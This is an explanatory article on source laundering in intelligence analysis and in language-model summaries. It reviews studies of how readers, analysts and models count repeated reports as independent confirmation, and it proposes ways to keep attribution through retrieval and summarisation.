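| Experiment | Four independent sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Japan articles, with readers naming the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| Japan articles, only readers who had said that independent sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
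| News articles on a bear seen at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first experiment, the repeated expert raised confidence by 0.61 standard deviations. The gap between one expert and four was 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. Poor memory does not explain this, because the pattern held even among readers who identified every source correctly. Extra information does not explain it either, because every supporting essay in the essay experiment contained the same six facts.

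The result for people who said that independent sources are more believable is weaker than it looks. Only about 40 of them read each version, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of six points. In the experiment where readers named their sources first, Yousif and colleagues found some discounting once they removed the most extreme answers. The safer conclusion is that readers discounted the repeated expert very little, rather than not at all.

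Readers could be right to give extra weight to several reports that share a source. If four journalists all chose the same economist, perhaps she is the best one to ask. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, found in six experiments with 1,197 British participants that people usually take agreement as a sign of accuracy, but less so when the informants are systematically biased. The argument about the economist does not apply to the dossier on the rocket fuel plant, because the newspaper and the partner service never chose the cousin as the best authority, and the newspaper may not even have known that he existed.

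The bear experiment is the most encouraging for intelligence. When the claim was about something a person could see, readers largely understood that four articles about one witness amounted to one sighting. Whether trucks carried fermentation tanks in 1999 is this kind of claim, whereas whether a government will go to war is closer to an economic forecast. But the bear articles named the witness, while readers of intelligence reports see descriptions of the source that can change from one service to the next.

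Later work has found large differences between people. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) had 75 people read fictitious social media posts about 60 claims and recorded their belief in each claim before and after. Only about a third responded to whether the posts relied on separate sources, and a quarter of that third found posts with a shared source more convincing than posts with separate ones. The journal article *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025) describes the same method with 78 American adults, most of whom also did not respond to whether the sources were independent.

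A longer series of posts can make the repetition easier to see. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. After four supporting posts, confidence had risen about equally whether the posts cited one expert or several. With more posts, it levelled off for one expert but kept rising for several. The two experiments, with 132 and 146 people, found the same pattern, but both covered the same topic, every post named its expert, and the researchers excluded participants who had clearly failed to register who was speaking. An official who reads ten items about "a defector with direct access" and "an Iraqi engineer" has no names to help identify repeated sources.

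These participants were students and members of the public, so trained analysts might do better. Still, the experiments give a rough standard for models. A model that counts four articles citing one economist as four opinions does about as badly as the average reader in the first experiment. To do better, it would have to discount the repeated expert by more than a few points. It should also at least match ordinary people on the bear.

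### What analysts do with a letter and a number

The Admiralty scale pairs a letter for the source's record with a number for the credibility of the item, but the officers who assign the marks tend not to judge the two separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that officers mostly choose matching pairs, such as B2 or C3. Miron, Patten and Halpin found in 1978 that officers used the source's reliability as a clue to the credibility of the information. Irwin and Mandel wrote in 2019 that B2 is reportedly the most common mark, because it sounds positive without sounding too sure. If officers choose the number to match the letter, the number adds little information.

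Readers also have trouble interpreting the marks. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains to compare pairs of reports with different marks, and separately to assign a probability to each mark. In a third of cases, a captain's probabilities either did not match their own comparison or left the comparison undecided.

In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked 57 intelligence analysts, across two experiments, how likely a report with a given mark was to be accurate, and later asked them again. The analysts seemed to give steadier answers when the letter and number agreed, as in A1, than when they conflicted, as in A5, but this result depended on how the researchers measured consistency. Canadian defence researchers more recently used a different measure to test 74 Canadian and British analysts, who gave their steadiest answers for partly mismatched marks such as A3. The researchers found the same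 pattern when they rescored the 2023 data. Analysts clearly contradict themselves, but whether conflicting marks are the cause remains open.

In the newer test, the analysts' ratings also depended heavily on how the question was worded. They rated E1 information (confirmed, but from an unreliable source) as more likely to be *accurate* than A5 information (improbable, but from an excellent source), yet they rated the A5 information as more *trustworthy*. The word "credible" caused a similar confusion in the Iraq estimate.

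A group of 175 members of the public gave answers broadly similar to the analysts'. This might mean that training makes little difference, or that the analysts had little of it, since only 62% of them said they knew the scales. Participants saw only the marks, not actual reports, so the results do not show how analysts weigh a report marked C3 when they can read it.

These findings lower the standard that a summary has to meet, but they don't remove it. Analysts rated information higher when either mark was better, so a summary that omits the marks loses information. But copying "F3" accurately into a summary does not ensure that two readers, or one reader on two days, will interpret it the same way. A sentence such as "nobody has tested this source" may work better than the code.

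### Competing hypotheses

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures that require analysts to write down the steps of their reasoning. US law has required agencies to use them since 2004. Analysis of competing hypotheses, which has eight steps, is among the best known. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes.

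1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views.
2. List the important evidence and arguments.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Compare the hypotheses by how much evidence counts against each one, and try to disprove them.
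6. Check whether the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, not only the leading one.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

Suppose an analyst applies this to the four reports in the invented dossier, and considers whether the plant makes rocket fuel or paint.

| Evidence | Rocket fuel | Paint |
|---|---|---|
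| Report 1: untested informant quoting his cousin | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Report 2: partner service | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Report 3: newspaper | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Report 4: new tanks | Consistent | Consistent |
| Items against | 0 | 3 |

The tanks drop out at the fourth step because they fit both hypotheses. Rocket fuel then leads by three items to none, but Reports 1 to 3 all come from one remark by the cousin, so the true lead is one weak item.

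The sixth step should catch this mistake, but it makes things worse. The analyst asks what would happen if the informant were a fraud, deletes Report 1 and finds that rocket fuel still leads by two. She concludes that her judgment does not depend on him, although it depends on him entirely. If she had put the three reports in one row, deleting that row would have left nothing in favour of rocket fuel.

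Some versions of the technique let analysts weight each row by credibility. If the analyst gives the untested informant half weight but the partner service and the newspaper full weight, because both are usually dependable, the total against paint is 2.5, and the two copies supply four-fifths of it. The weighting helps launder the claim, because the cousin's remark counts for more after a respectable organisation has repeated it.

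It would have helped if she had added the hypothesis "the plant makes paint and the cousin guessed wrong". All four reports would have been consistent with it, so rocket fuel would have fit them no better. But an analyst who thinks of that hypothesis already suspects that the reports depend on the cousin. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, that working through the evidence item by item discourages analysts from considering how the items depend on one another.

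### The quality of information check

The US government's *Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 handbook of these techniques, also describes a quality of information check, which examines the sources directly. Analysts may begin with a database of reports sorted by source type and date, with notes on each source's strengths and weaknesses. They then follow these steps.

1. Review all the sources for accuracy.
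2. Identify those on which the judgment most depends.
3. Look for strong corroboration of the critical reports.
4. Re-examine information that analysts dismissed earlier.
5. Flag any report that an agency has recalled, and review judgments that relied on it.
6. Check that ambiguous information carries proper caveats.
7. State how much confidence the sources deserve.

Several of these steps correspond to errors analysts made over Iraq. They dismissed the wall that blocked the path of Curveball's trailers, and they reused a known fabricator's report. But the fifth step would not have caught that report, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had not recalled it.

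The third step matters most for the invented dossier, but it works only if the analyst asks how each source got its information. She could trace the newspaper article to officials who had read Report 2, but might still be unable to link Report 2 to the informant, whom the partner service does not name. The check would at least make her record that she doesn't know whether the two reports are independent, which a matrix with one row for each report has no place for.

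### What the trials found

Agencies adopted these techniques long before anyone tested them properly, and most tests have been of the analysis of competing hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use either the technique or their own approach. The analysts judged which of four tribes a person belonged to, given each tribe's size and how common certain traits were in it, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the researchers thought the technique might make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

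Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, reported that analysts using the technique were better at assessing which information was useful, but those without it were slightly more accurate and gave more coherent probabilities. These two papers describe the same experiment, so they count as one trial.

Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement from simple statistics. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% and then averaged the analysts' answers, which reduced the mean error by 61%. Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, so it would work less well on a team whose members had all read the same summary.

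Unlike intelligence work, the tribe task used exact figures that everyone could trust. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 participants evidence that varied in source reliability and information credibility. People who used analysis of competing hypotheses did no better than those who used no technique, and they gave too much weight to evidence that did little to separate the hypotheses. This trial comes closest to the present question, but it tested whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another, not whether people noticed that reports shared an origin.

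The layout of the matrix may also matter. In their 2024 paper, Dhami, Belton and colleagues found that people showed less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns. The standard layout, with hypotheses across the top, did not reduce the bias. Most of the intelligence analysts they tested showed no confirmation bias, which casts some doubt on how much analysts need a technique to reduce it.

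Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock criticized these techniques more broadly in 2018. They argued that the designers treat each bias as an error in one direction, so analysts who push against overconfidence may end up underconfident. They also argued that splitting a judgment into many steps can add noise, because people are inconsistent at each step. An analyst who compares 20 reports with four hypotheses makes 80 judgments before reaching a conclusion. The studies of source ratings make the second concern plausible, since analysts who saw the same mark twice often gave it two different values.

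### The case for a visible record

Defenders reply that accuracy is only part of the techniques' purpose. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a summary of a handbook, emphasises that breaking a problem into steps opens an analyst's thinking to colleagues' criticism. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, accepts that gains in accuracy may be modest. He argues that the techniques still reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgment and leave a record that others can review as events develop, as the UK Cabinet Office does with its intelligence assessments. A record of the reasons for old judgments also makes it easier for analysts to learn from feedback on them.

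There is a little evidence that structured techniques have benefits other than accuracy. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that agencies had made little effort to assess the techniques. In a small sample of the agencies' publications, those that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of possible outcomes. The sample was too limited to show that the techniques were the reason, since more careful analysts may also be more likely to use them.

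The argument about review is reasonable and applies directly to source laundering. A colleague who reads the matrix for the rocket fuel plant can see three separate rows and ask where the newspaper got its story, while one who reads only "multiple sources confirm" doesn't know which sources to ask about. But the matrix helps only if someone examines it and the rows record how each source learned what it reported. None of the trials above tested whether a second reader finds more errors with a matrix than without one, which is the benefit Gustafson claims.

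## How a model's summary loses track of who said what

A matrix of evidence keeps each report in its own row, but a summary produced by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not keep reports separate. A claim can lose its source when the software splits the reports, stores the passages, ranks them or puts them in the model's input, and again when the model writes the summary. The first four steps happen before the model starts writing, so even a very good model cannot restore source information lost in them.

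For example, suppose Report 1 in the invented dossier about the rocket fuel plant opens with a header giving the F3 rating, the date and a description, "first-time source with indirect access". The source heard about the plant from his cousin, according to the next paragraph. Two paragraphs about the site follow, and the second begins, "The plant may make rocket fuel."

### Splitting and storing

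Many programs split documents by length, often at a few hundred characters. The last paragraph of Report 1 then becomes a separate passage that still contains "may" but not the cousin, the rating, the date or the description. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) says that splitting typically discards a document's author, date and section structure.

A passage without these details is also easy to confuse with others. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 non-disclosure agreements that were almost identical apart from names and dates. More than 95% of the passages the software returned came from the wrong agreement. Intelligence reports also follow standard formats, so a question about one plant might bring back a paragraph about another.

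Reuter and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and added it to the start of each of that document's passages before storing them. Across four sets of legal documents, this roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. Two legal experts helped design summaries with more of the details that distinguish one contract from another, but these worked no better overall. The researchers suspect that a strong summary can outweigh the passage's own content when the software converts both into numbers.

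It may be safer to store a source's rating, date and description in separate database fields and attach them after the search than to put them in front of every passage. A label that a model writes to help the search may not contain them anyway. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the usual pattern as "This section discusses X in the context of document Y about Z", which leaves out who said X and whether they are reliable.

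Some systems add information about the surrounding document only to the numbers that represent a passage, not to its text. *ConTra* (2026) points out that a second program, which reads the text of the candidate passages to put them in a better order, cannot use this information. The model that writes the summary cannot use it either, because it also receives only the text.

*Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* goes further and proposes combining information on one topic from several documents into a single stored passage. That may suit a company's technical manuals, but in the dossier it would merge Reports 1, 2 and 3 before anyone had asked a question, and the analyst would retrieve a paragraph that no single source had written.

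### Ranking the passages

If the analyst asks whether the plant makes rocket fuel, the search ranks the paragraph containing "rocket fuel" high. The paragraph about the cousin ranks lower because it does not mention fuel. The image report may also rank lower because it mentions only tanks with several possible uses.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how often a search finds every fact needed to answer a question. They used 50 questions about 609 news articles, and each question needed two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. The questions were not about sourcing, but a claim and the account of where it came from are also two facts in different places, so a search that finds one will often miss the other.

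A recall notice is even harder to find. Suppose the agency withdraws Report 1 because the informant made it up. The notice might give the report's serial number and never mention the plant, so a search for the plant would miss it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's notice about the Iraqi defector failed in much the same way, because nobody had attached it to his report. The agency needs a link in its database that removes or marks every passage from a recalled report, since better searching would not reliably solve this. Even then, the partner service's report and the newspaper article would stay in the archive, since neither mentions Report 1.

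### Filling the prompt

The simplest software builds the prompt, the text given to the model, by joining the chosen passages in order of rank, without marking where one report ends and the next begins. Banerjee and colleagues compared this with a method that put each document's title and abstract back around its passages, and with giving the model every document in full. Each question concerned one of eleven research papers, identified only by an author's surname or a few words of the title. A model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

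| Model | Three bare passages | Three passages with titles and abstracts | All eleven papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Restoring the titles helped four of the five models, and providing full documents helped all five. There were only 38 answerable questions, so a gap of 0.05 amounts to about two answers. The consistent advantage of full documents is more convincing than any single difference.

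### How several speakers become none

A source label that reaches the model can still be missing from its summary. Reports 1, 2 and 3 all include the claim that the plant makes rocket fuel, but they attribute it to a cousin, a partner service's source and some officials. A summary that keeps only what the reports have in common therefore leaves out the attributions. It might read "The plant makes rocket fuel" or "Reports indicate that the plant makes rocket fuel", and a reader of either sentence doesn't know which source to ask about.

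The instructions given to a model can encourage this. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that summarises groups of related material, then condenses those summaries into three to five sentences. Under the prompt it prints for the last stage, the model must not mention the earlier steps and must write "as if summarizing a single situation". The model must also acknowledge conflict wherever an earlier step has flagged it. But the last stage works only from the earlier summaries, so if an earlier summary left out the cousin, the final one cannot name him.

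One remedy is to have the model write a separate line for each report before combining them. Software could print each report's number, date and rating from the database and leave only the claim for the model to write, so the model could not change a rating such as "F3" in that line. The combined sentence would still need checking against those lines, and the summary would be longer.

### Whether models weigh the quality of a source

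Keeping the source label helps only if the model or the reader uses it. In 2024, Wan and colleagues studied how the relevance and style of evidence affect models' answers, but not how its source affects them. Researchers have since tested the effect of the source.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave pairs of records about fictional people, places and organisations to 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The two records differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the versions. The researchers first measured how likely it was to choose each version when neither record named a source, then added invented sources and measured the change. For example, if a model chose a version 50% of the time without source labels and 65% of the time when a government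 agency was named as its source, the label raised the figure by 15 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a record with any named source over one marked as having none. This last result is a concern for intelligence work because it suggests that even a label for an untested informant could make a claim more persuasive.

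The order changed when the researchers showed a government record once and a conflicting record from one social media user twice, word for word. All 13 models favoured the social media user, with an average shift of about 30 points. Two different users with identical records produced a similar shift of about 34 points. But when the researchers printed that record once and named both users in its header, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. Repeating the text mattered far more than the number of people behind it. This result doesn't show how models count copies in longer summaries, but it gives software designers a reason to print a duplicated claim once, with all its sources listed beside it.

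Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original order. Additional training worked better in the smaller Gemma model they retrained, where it reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% when combined with a prompt about credibility, and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

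The test conditions were artificial, because the models had to pick an answer from tables instead of prose, without reasoning in steps. A newer model with time to reason might do better. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models rarely chose it, although the records could not settle the question. The test also compared types of source, not reliability ratings, so it does not show whether a model treats an F3 report differently from a B2.

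Preferring institutional sources is often sensible, but in the dossier it would favour the newspaper and the partner service, which only repeat the informant. Their reports would add weight to the claim, as they did when the analyst weighted the rows of the matrix.

### Built-in preferences for particular outlets

Models also respond to the names of real organisations. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and versions of Llama and Qwen. They attributed news stories with the same meaning to different outlets and asked the models which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and the larger models had stronger preferences.

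They then gave the models real articles on 3,855 events, one each from the political left, centre and right, and asked them to choose one per event. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar pattern in the sources chatbots cited. ChatGPT and Claude cited the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN most often and right-leaning outlets least, while Gemini mostly cited outlets that were not on the researchers' list.

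The form of a source's name also affects how a model treats it. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when Khan and colleagues gave its name, but only 53% of the time when they gave its social media handle. A model might likewise weigh the same informant differently depending on which service's description it read.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied models that read pictures of news pages. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much effect on the model's credibility judgment as the difference between a well-sourced article and one full of warning signs. The model ranked eight outlets much as a professional rating service did, though it overrated the Daily Mail. But an outlet's reputation could outweigh the evidence in the article, and that evidence is what an analyst most needs to see when a respected service passes on a weak report.

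### What reviewers objected to in a public service

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an Icelandic service that used Google's Gemini models to answer questions about the European Union, shortly before the service relaunched for a referendum. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed its answers and flagged any source they thought unsuitable.

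They flagged at least one source in 65 (35%) of the 187 answers that relied on web searches. Of the 110 flagged web sources, they judged 87 untrustworthy and 23 irrelevant. In their comments, they objected most often to partisan outlets (17 comments), opinion pieces (16) and secondary reports cited when the original was available (15). Under ICD 206, US analysts should avoid the last of these by citing the most original source.

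The system's instructions already told it to prefer primary and authoritative sources and included a list of trusted sites. When the researchers removed it, the share of citations to those sites fell from 21% to 12%, but most citations went to other sites with or without the list. Good writing did not indicate good sources either. Reviewers approved the language of 73% of the answers with a flagged source and 83% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

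Most flags came from a single reviewer, and the researchers could not measure how much reviewers agreed about them. The choice of sources also depended heavily on the setup. The service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in 287 web answers, but in a test a few days apart, with the same questions and almost the same prompt, the same model cited it 50 times.

### When the reports disagree

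A summary can omit a dispute as easily as it omits who said what, and omitting the speakers makes the dispute easier to hide. It can include both "The plant makes rocket fuel" and "The plant makes paint" only if the reader learns that different people said them.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 contentious questions from Wan and colleagues' collection, such as whether endless scrolling is good web design. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B each wrote answers from documents that contradicted one another. The researchers split each answer into single claims and had a model check every claim against every document. About half the claims had support from one document and opposition from another. For GPT-5.4 Mini the share was 51%, and prompts that asked for balance lowered it only to 50%.

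The measure may be too harsh on some answers. If an answer gives each side its own sentence, the measure could count two disputed claims, even though the reader has learned of the dispute. But a single sentence that acknowledged both sides would count as supported, so the models could have scored much better.

In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) found that the wording of the prompt had a far larger effect. They took conflicting claims about a battle in 1462 from the Romanian and Turkish editions of Wikipedia and asked a model to summarise them under four instructions. A separate model instance scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

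| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise these sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, and state which source says what | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the plain instruction, the model often chose one side's version of events. The perfect scores for the last instruction come from one event, and the automatic judge looked for what the prompt had requested. An earlier step had also extracted the claims and paired the conflicting ones, whereas the models that Liu and colleagues tested had to find the conflicts themselves, which may be the harder part.

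Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) also separated the two tasks in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, using film reviews. When models had to reconcile the critics as they wrote, GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. They then had a model record each critic's verdict on matters such as plot and pacing, and used a formula to find the overall verdict that differed least from the individual ones. When the models only had to put that overall verdict into words, the weaker ones scored about as well as the stronger ones. However, the overall verdict is a compromise that doesn't show which critic thought what. A similar loss occurred in the CIA's white paper on Iraq, which kept the disagreement about the aluminium tubes but removed the Department of Energy's name.

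A model's reasoning may also mention a conflict that its answer leaves out. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude model, documents that contradicted facts the models had already stated correctly. Only about a third of the answers mentioned the contradiction. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning, which many chat programs hide, than in their answers. Readers of the memorandum about Curveball similarly did not learn how strongly one officer had objected, but an agency that kept a model's reasoning could search it for doubts missing from the answer.

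### Reading the whole file

The strongest argument for models is that they can read everything. Banerjee and colleagues hid two related facts in up to a million characters of unrelated sentences. At every length, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered at least 98% of the questions that required both facts. Curveball's hundred or so reports would fit in a million characters if each were 10,000 characters long. An analyst can therefore give the model a whole case file without splitting or ranking it, and each report can keep its header. The test was easy because the filler looked nothing like the facts, and a file of a hundred similar reports would be harder.

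Asking a model for sources need not make its answers worse. In a more difficult test, with book passages of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained between 9 and 19 percentage points of accuracy when they had to give the line numbers behind each answer. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained nothing. Requiring such references seems to help some models find the right text, but these results don't show whether a reader can use the references to check a claim.

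Models can also produce a warning that their sources are insufficient. The Icelandic service had a second mode that drew only on its own archive of expert articles. Of the answers in that mode that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the archive did not contain enough information. Reviewers marked these answers as failures, but such a statement would serve an official better than "multiple sources confirm".

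For the four reports on the rocket fuel plant, the analyst should give the model the full texts with their headers, ask for one line per report with its speaker and rating, and tell it to preserve any disagreement. A model that followed these instructions would keep the mention of the cousin, the F3 rating and the word "may". But it would still list the partner service and the newspaper as separate speakers, because their reports do not show that both rely on the same man.

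## How copies of one report come to count as several

A summary that lists the informant, the partner service and the newspaper separately can lead its reader to count them as three sources. How much this inflates the reader's confidence depends on what each later report adds to the first. In simple cases, probability theory gives the exact amount.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose reports of a certain kind are right 65% of the time, and an analyst starts out thinking the plant is as likely to make rocket fuel as not. One report in favour gives her odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86 to 1. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 1.86, so three that agree give about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. If the second and third only copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not it was right, so they add no evidence and she should stay at 65%.

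Many real cases fall between copies and independent reports. Two reports from the same informant a month apart are not copies, because he may have seen more in the meantime, but if he misunderstands what the plant does, both will probably be wrong. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measures this overlap as dependence, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also calculates how many independent reports three agreeing ones are worth. The table gives these figures and adds the probability an analyst should reach after starting at 50%.

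| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing yes-or-no reports | Resulting probability | Worth by the formula for normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 1 |

The last column comes from a result that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985. It applies to reports that give a number, such as a plant's yearly output, with errors that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If k such reports have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

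k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. With a correlation of 0.6, a hundred reports are worth 1.66 independent ones, so a source who files a hundred times, as Curveball did, need not add much to what he gave in the first few.

Yes-or-no reports are worth slightly less than numerical ones because it takes fewer of them to establish what the source believes. Suppose the source is right 69% of the time and each report garbles his view 10% of the time, which gives a reliability of 65% and a dependence of 0.6. Once three reports agree, the analyst can be almost certain what the source believes, but more reports can't raise her confidence that he is right above 69%. Additional numerical reports help slightly more because averaging them keeps reducing the small errors in each.

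In the yes-or-no case, the worth of a set of reports also depends on whether they agree. If two of a source's three reports favour rocket fuel and one does not, the set is worth exactly one report at any dependence below 1. The formula for normal errors, by contrast, gives the same worth regardless of the reports' content.

Treating dependent reports as independent mainly makes people too sure of their conclusions. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a test with 16 reports that all came from one original piece of evidence. A method that pooled them as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that tracked where the reports came from. The gap closed as more of the 16 reports had separate origins, so the number of reports alone did not predict how badly the first method would do.

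### How often published reports are copies

Outsiders cannot count copies in an intelligence archive, but they can count them in the press, which analysts also read. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports a search for copies among 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. The software split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if they shared about 60% or more of those runs.

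The software linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out the matches for many copies. The linked articles formed 12,243 groups. Most groups spanned only two outlets, but 165 spanned between 11 and 50.

To find out why articles matched, the researchers classified 150 linked pairs.

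| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Papers with the same owner sharing content | 40 |
| Other licensed content, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| Software error, such as two identical login pages | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. To check them, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed on every pair about whether one report depended on another. Leaving out lines that recur across many articles, such as login text, removed most of the software's errors.

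### One report against three copies

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as where one of them was born, so that a model could judge the claims only from the reports. Four models judged each claim true or false after reading one or more reports from invented outlets. Two of the models, Llama 3.2 (the version with 3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), are small and run on a local computer. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are Google services now well behind the company's current models.

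The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. Adding two copies of a report made Llama 3.2 and phi4 accept more claims, much as independent confirmation should. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and Flash already accepted almost any claim after one report. The two small models accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three, and the researchers could not determine why.

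A choice between true and false might exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also offered "unsure". After one report, phi4 chose "unsure" for 68% of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 89%. After three copies of the report, phi4 called 96% of the claims true and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 59% true. A model that made the same shift when writing a summary could turn "one report claims" into "reports confirm".

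The last column matters most for the invented dossier on the rocket fuel plant, whose three reports come from different organisations and are worded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly wary of identical text but believed every claim that three outlets worded differently, even though the researchers had not tried to present those reports as independent. The model apparently treated different wording as a sign of separate sources, but paraphrasing a single report also produces different wording.

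Outlet names had more effect on Llama 3.2, which accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, while phi4 still accepted 62%. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims when identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC than when it appeared under invented names.

### Telling the model that the reports share a source

The note in the table described all the reports as reprints of one wire story, amounting to one source. It made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. With the note, Flash was somewhat more cautious about three copies and accepted only 20% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 76% to 0%.

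That correction is too large. A single report without a note had convinced Gemini 2.5 Pro 64% of the time, so learning that three reports were really one should have brought it back to about that level. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It seems to have read the note as a warning against the claim. A summary that made the same mistake might lead an official to dismiss a report that deserved consideration, though it would not launder a weak source.

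The researchers also replaced the note with a plain table listing each report's outlet and the number of the original wire story. The table reduced acceptance to 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, but left phi4 at 88%. It worked better than the explicit note for Flash and Llama 3.2, which suggests that an agency should attach each report's origin as data even if it also writes instructions about origins.

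Falsely telling the models that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of them. But telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that differently worded versions were rewrites of one story lowered its acceptance from 100% to 36%, even though it could not check whether this was true.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

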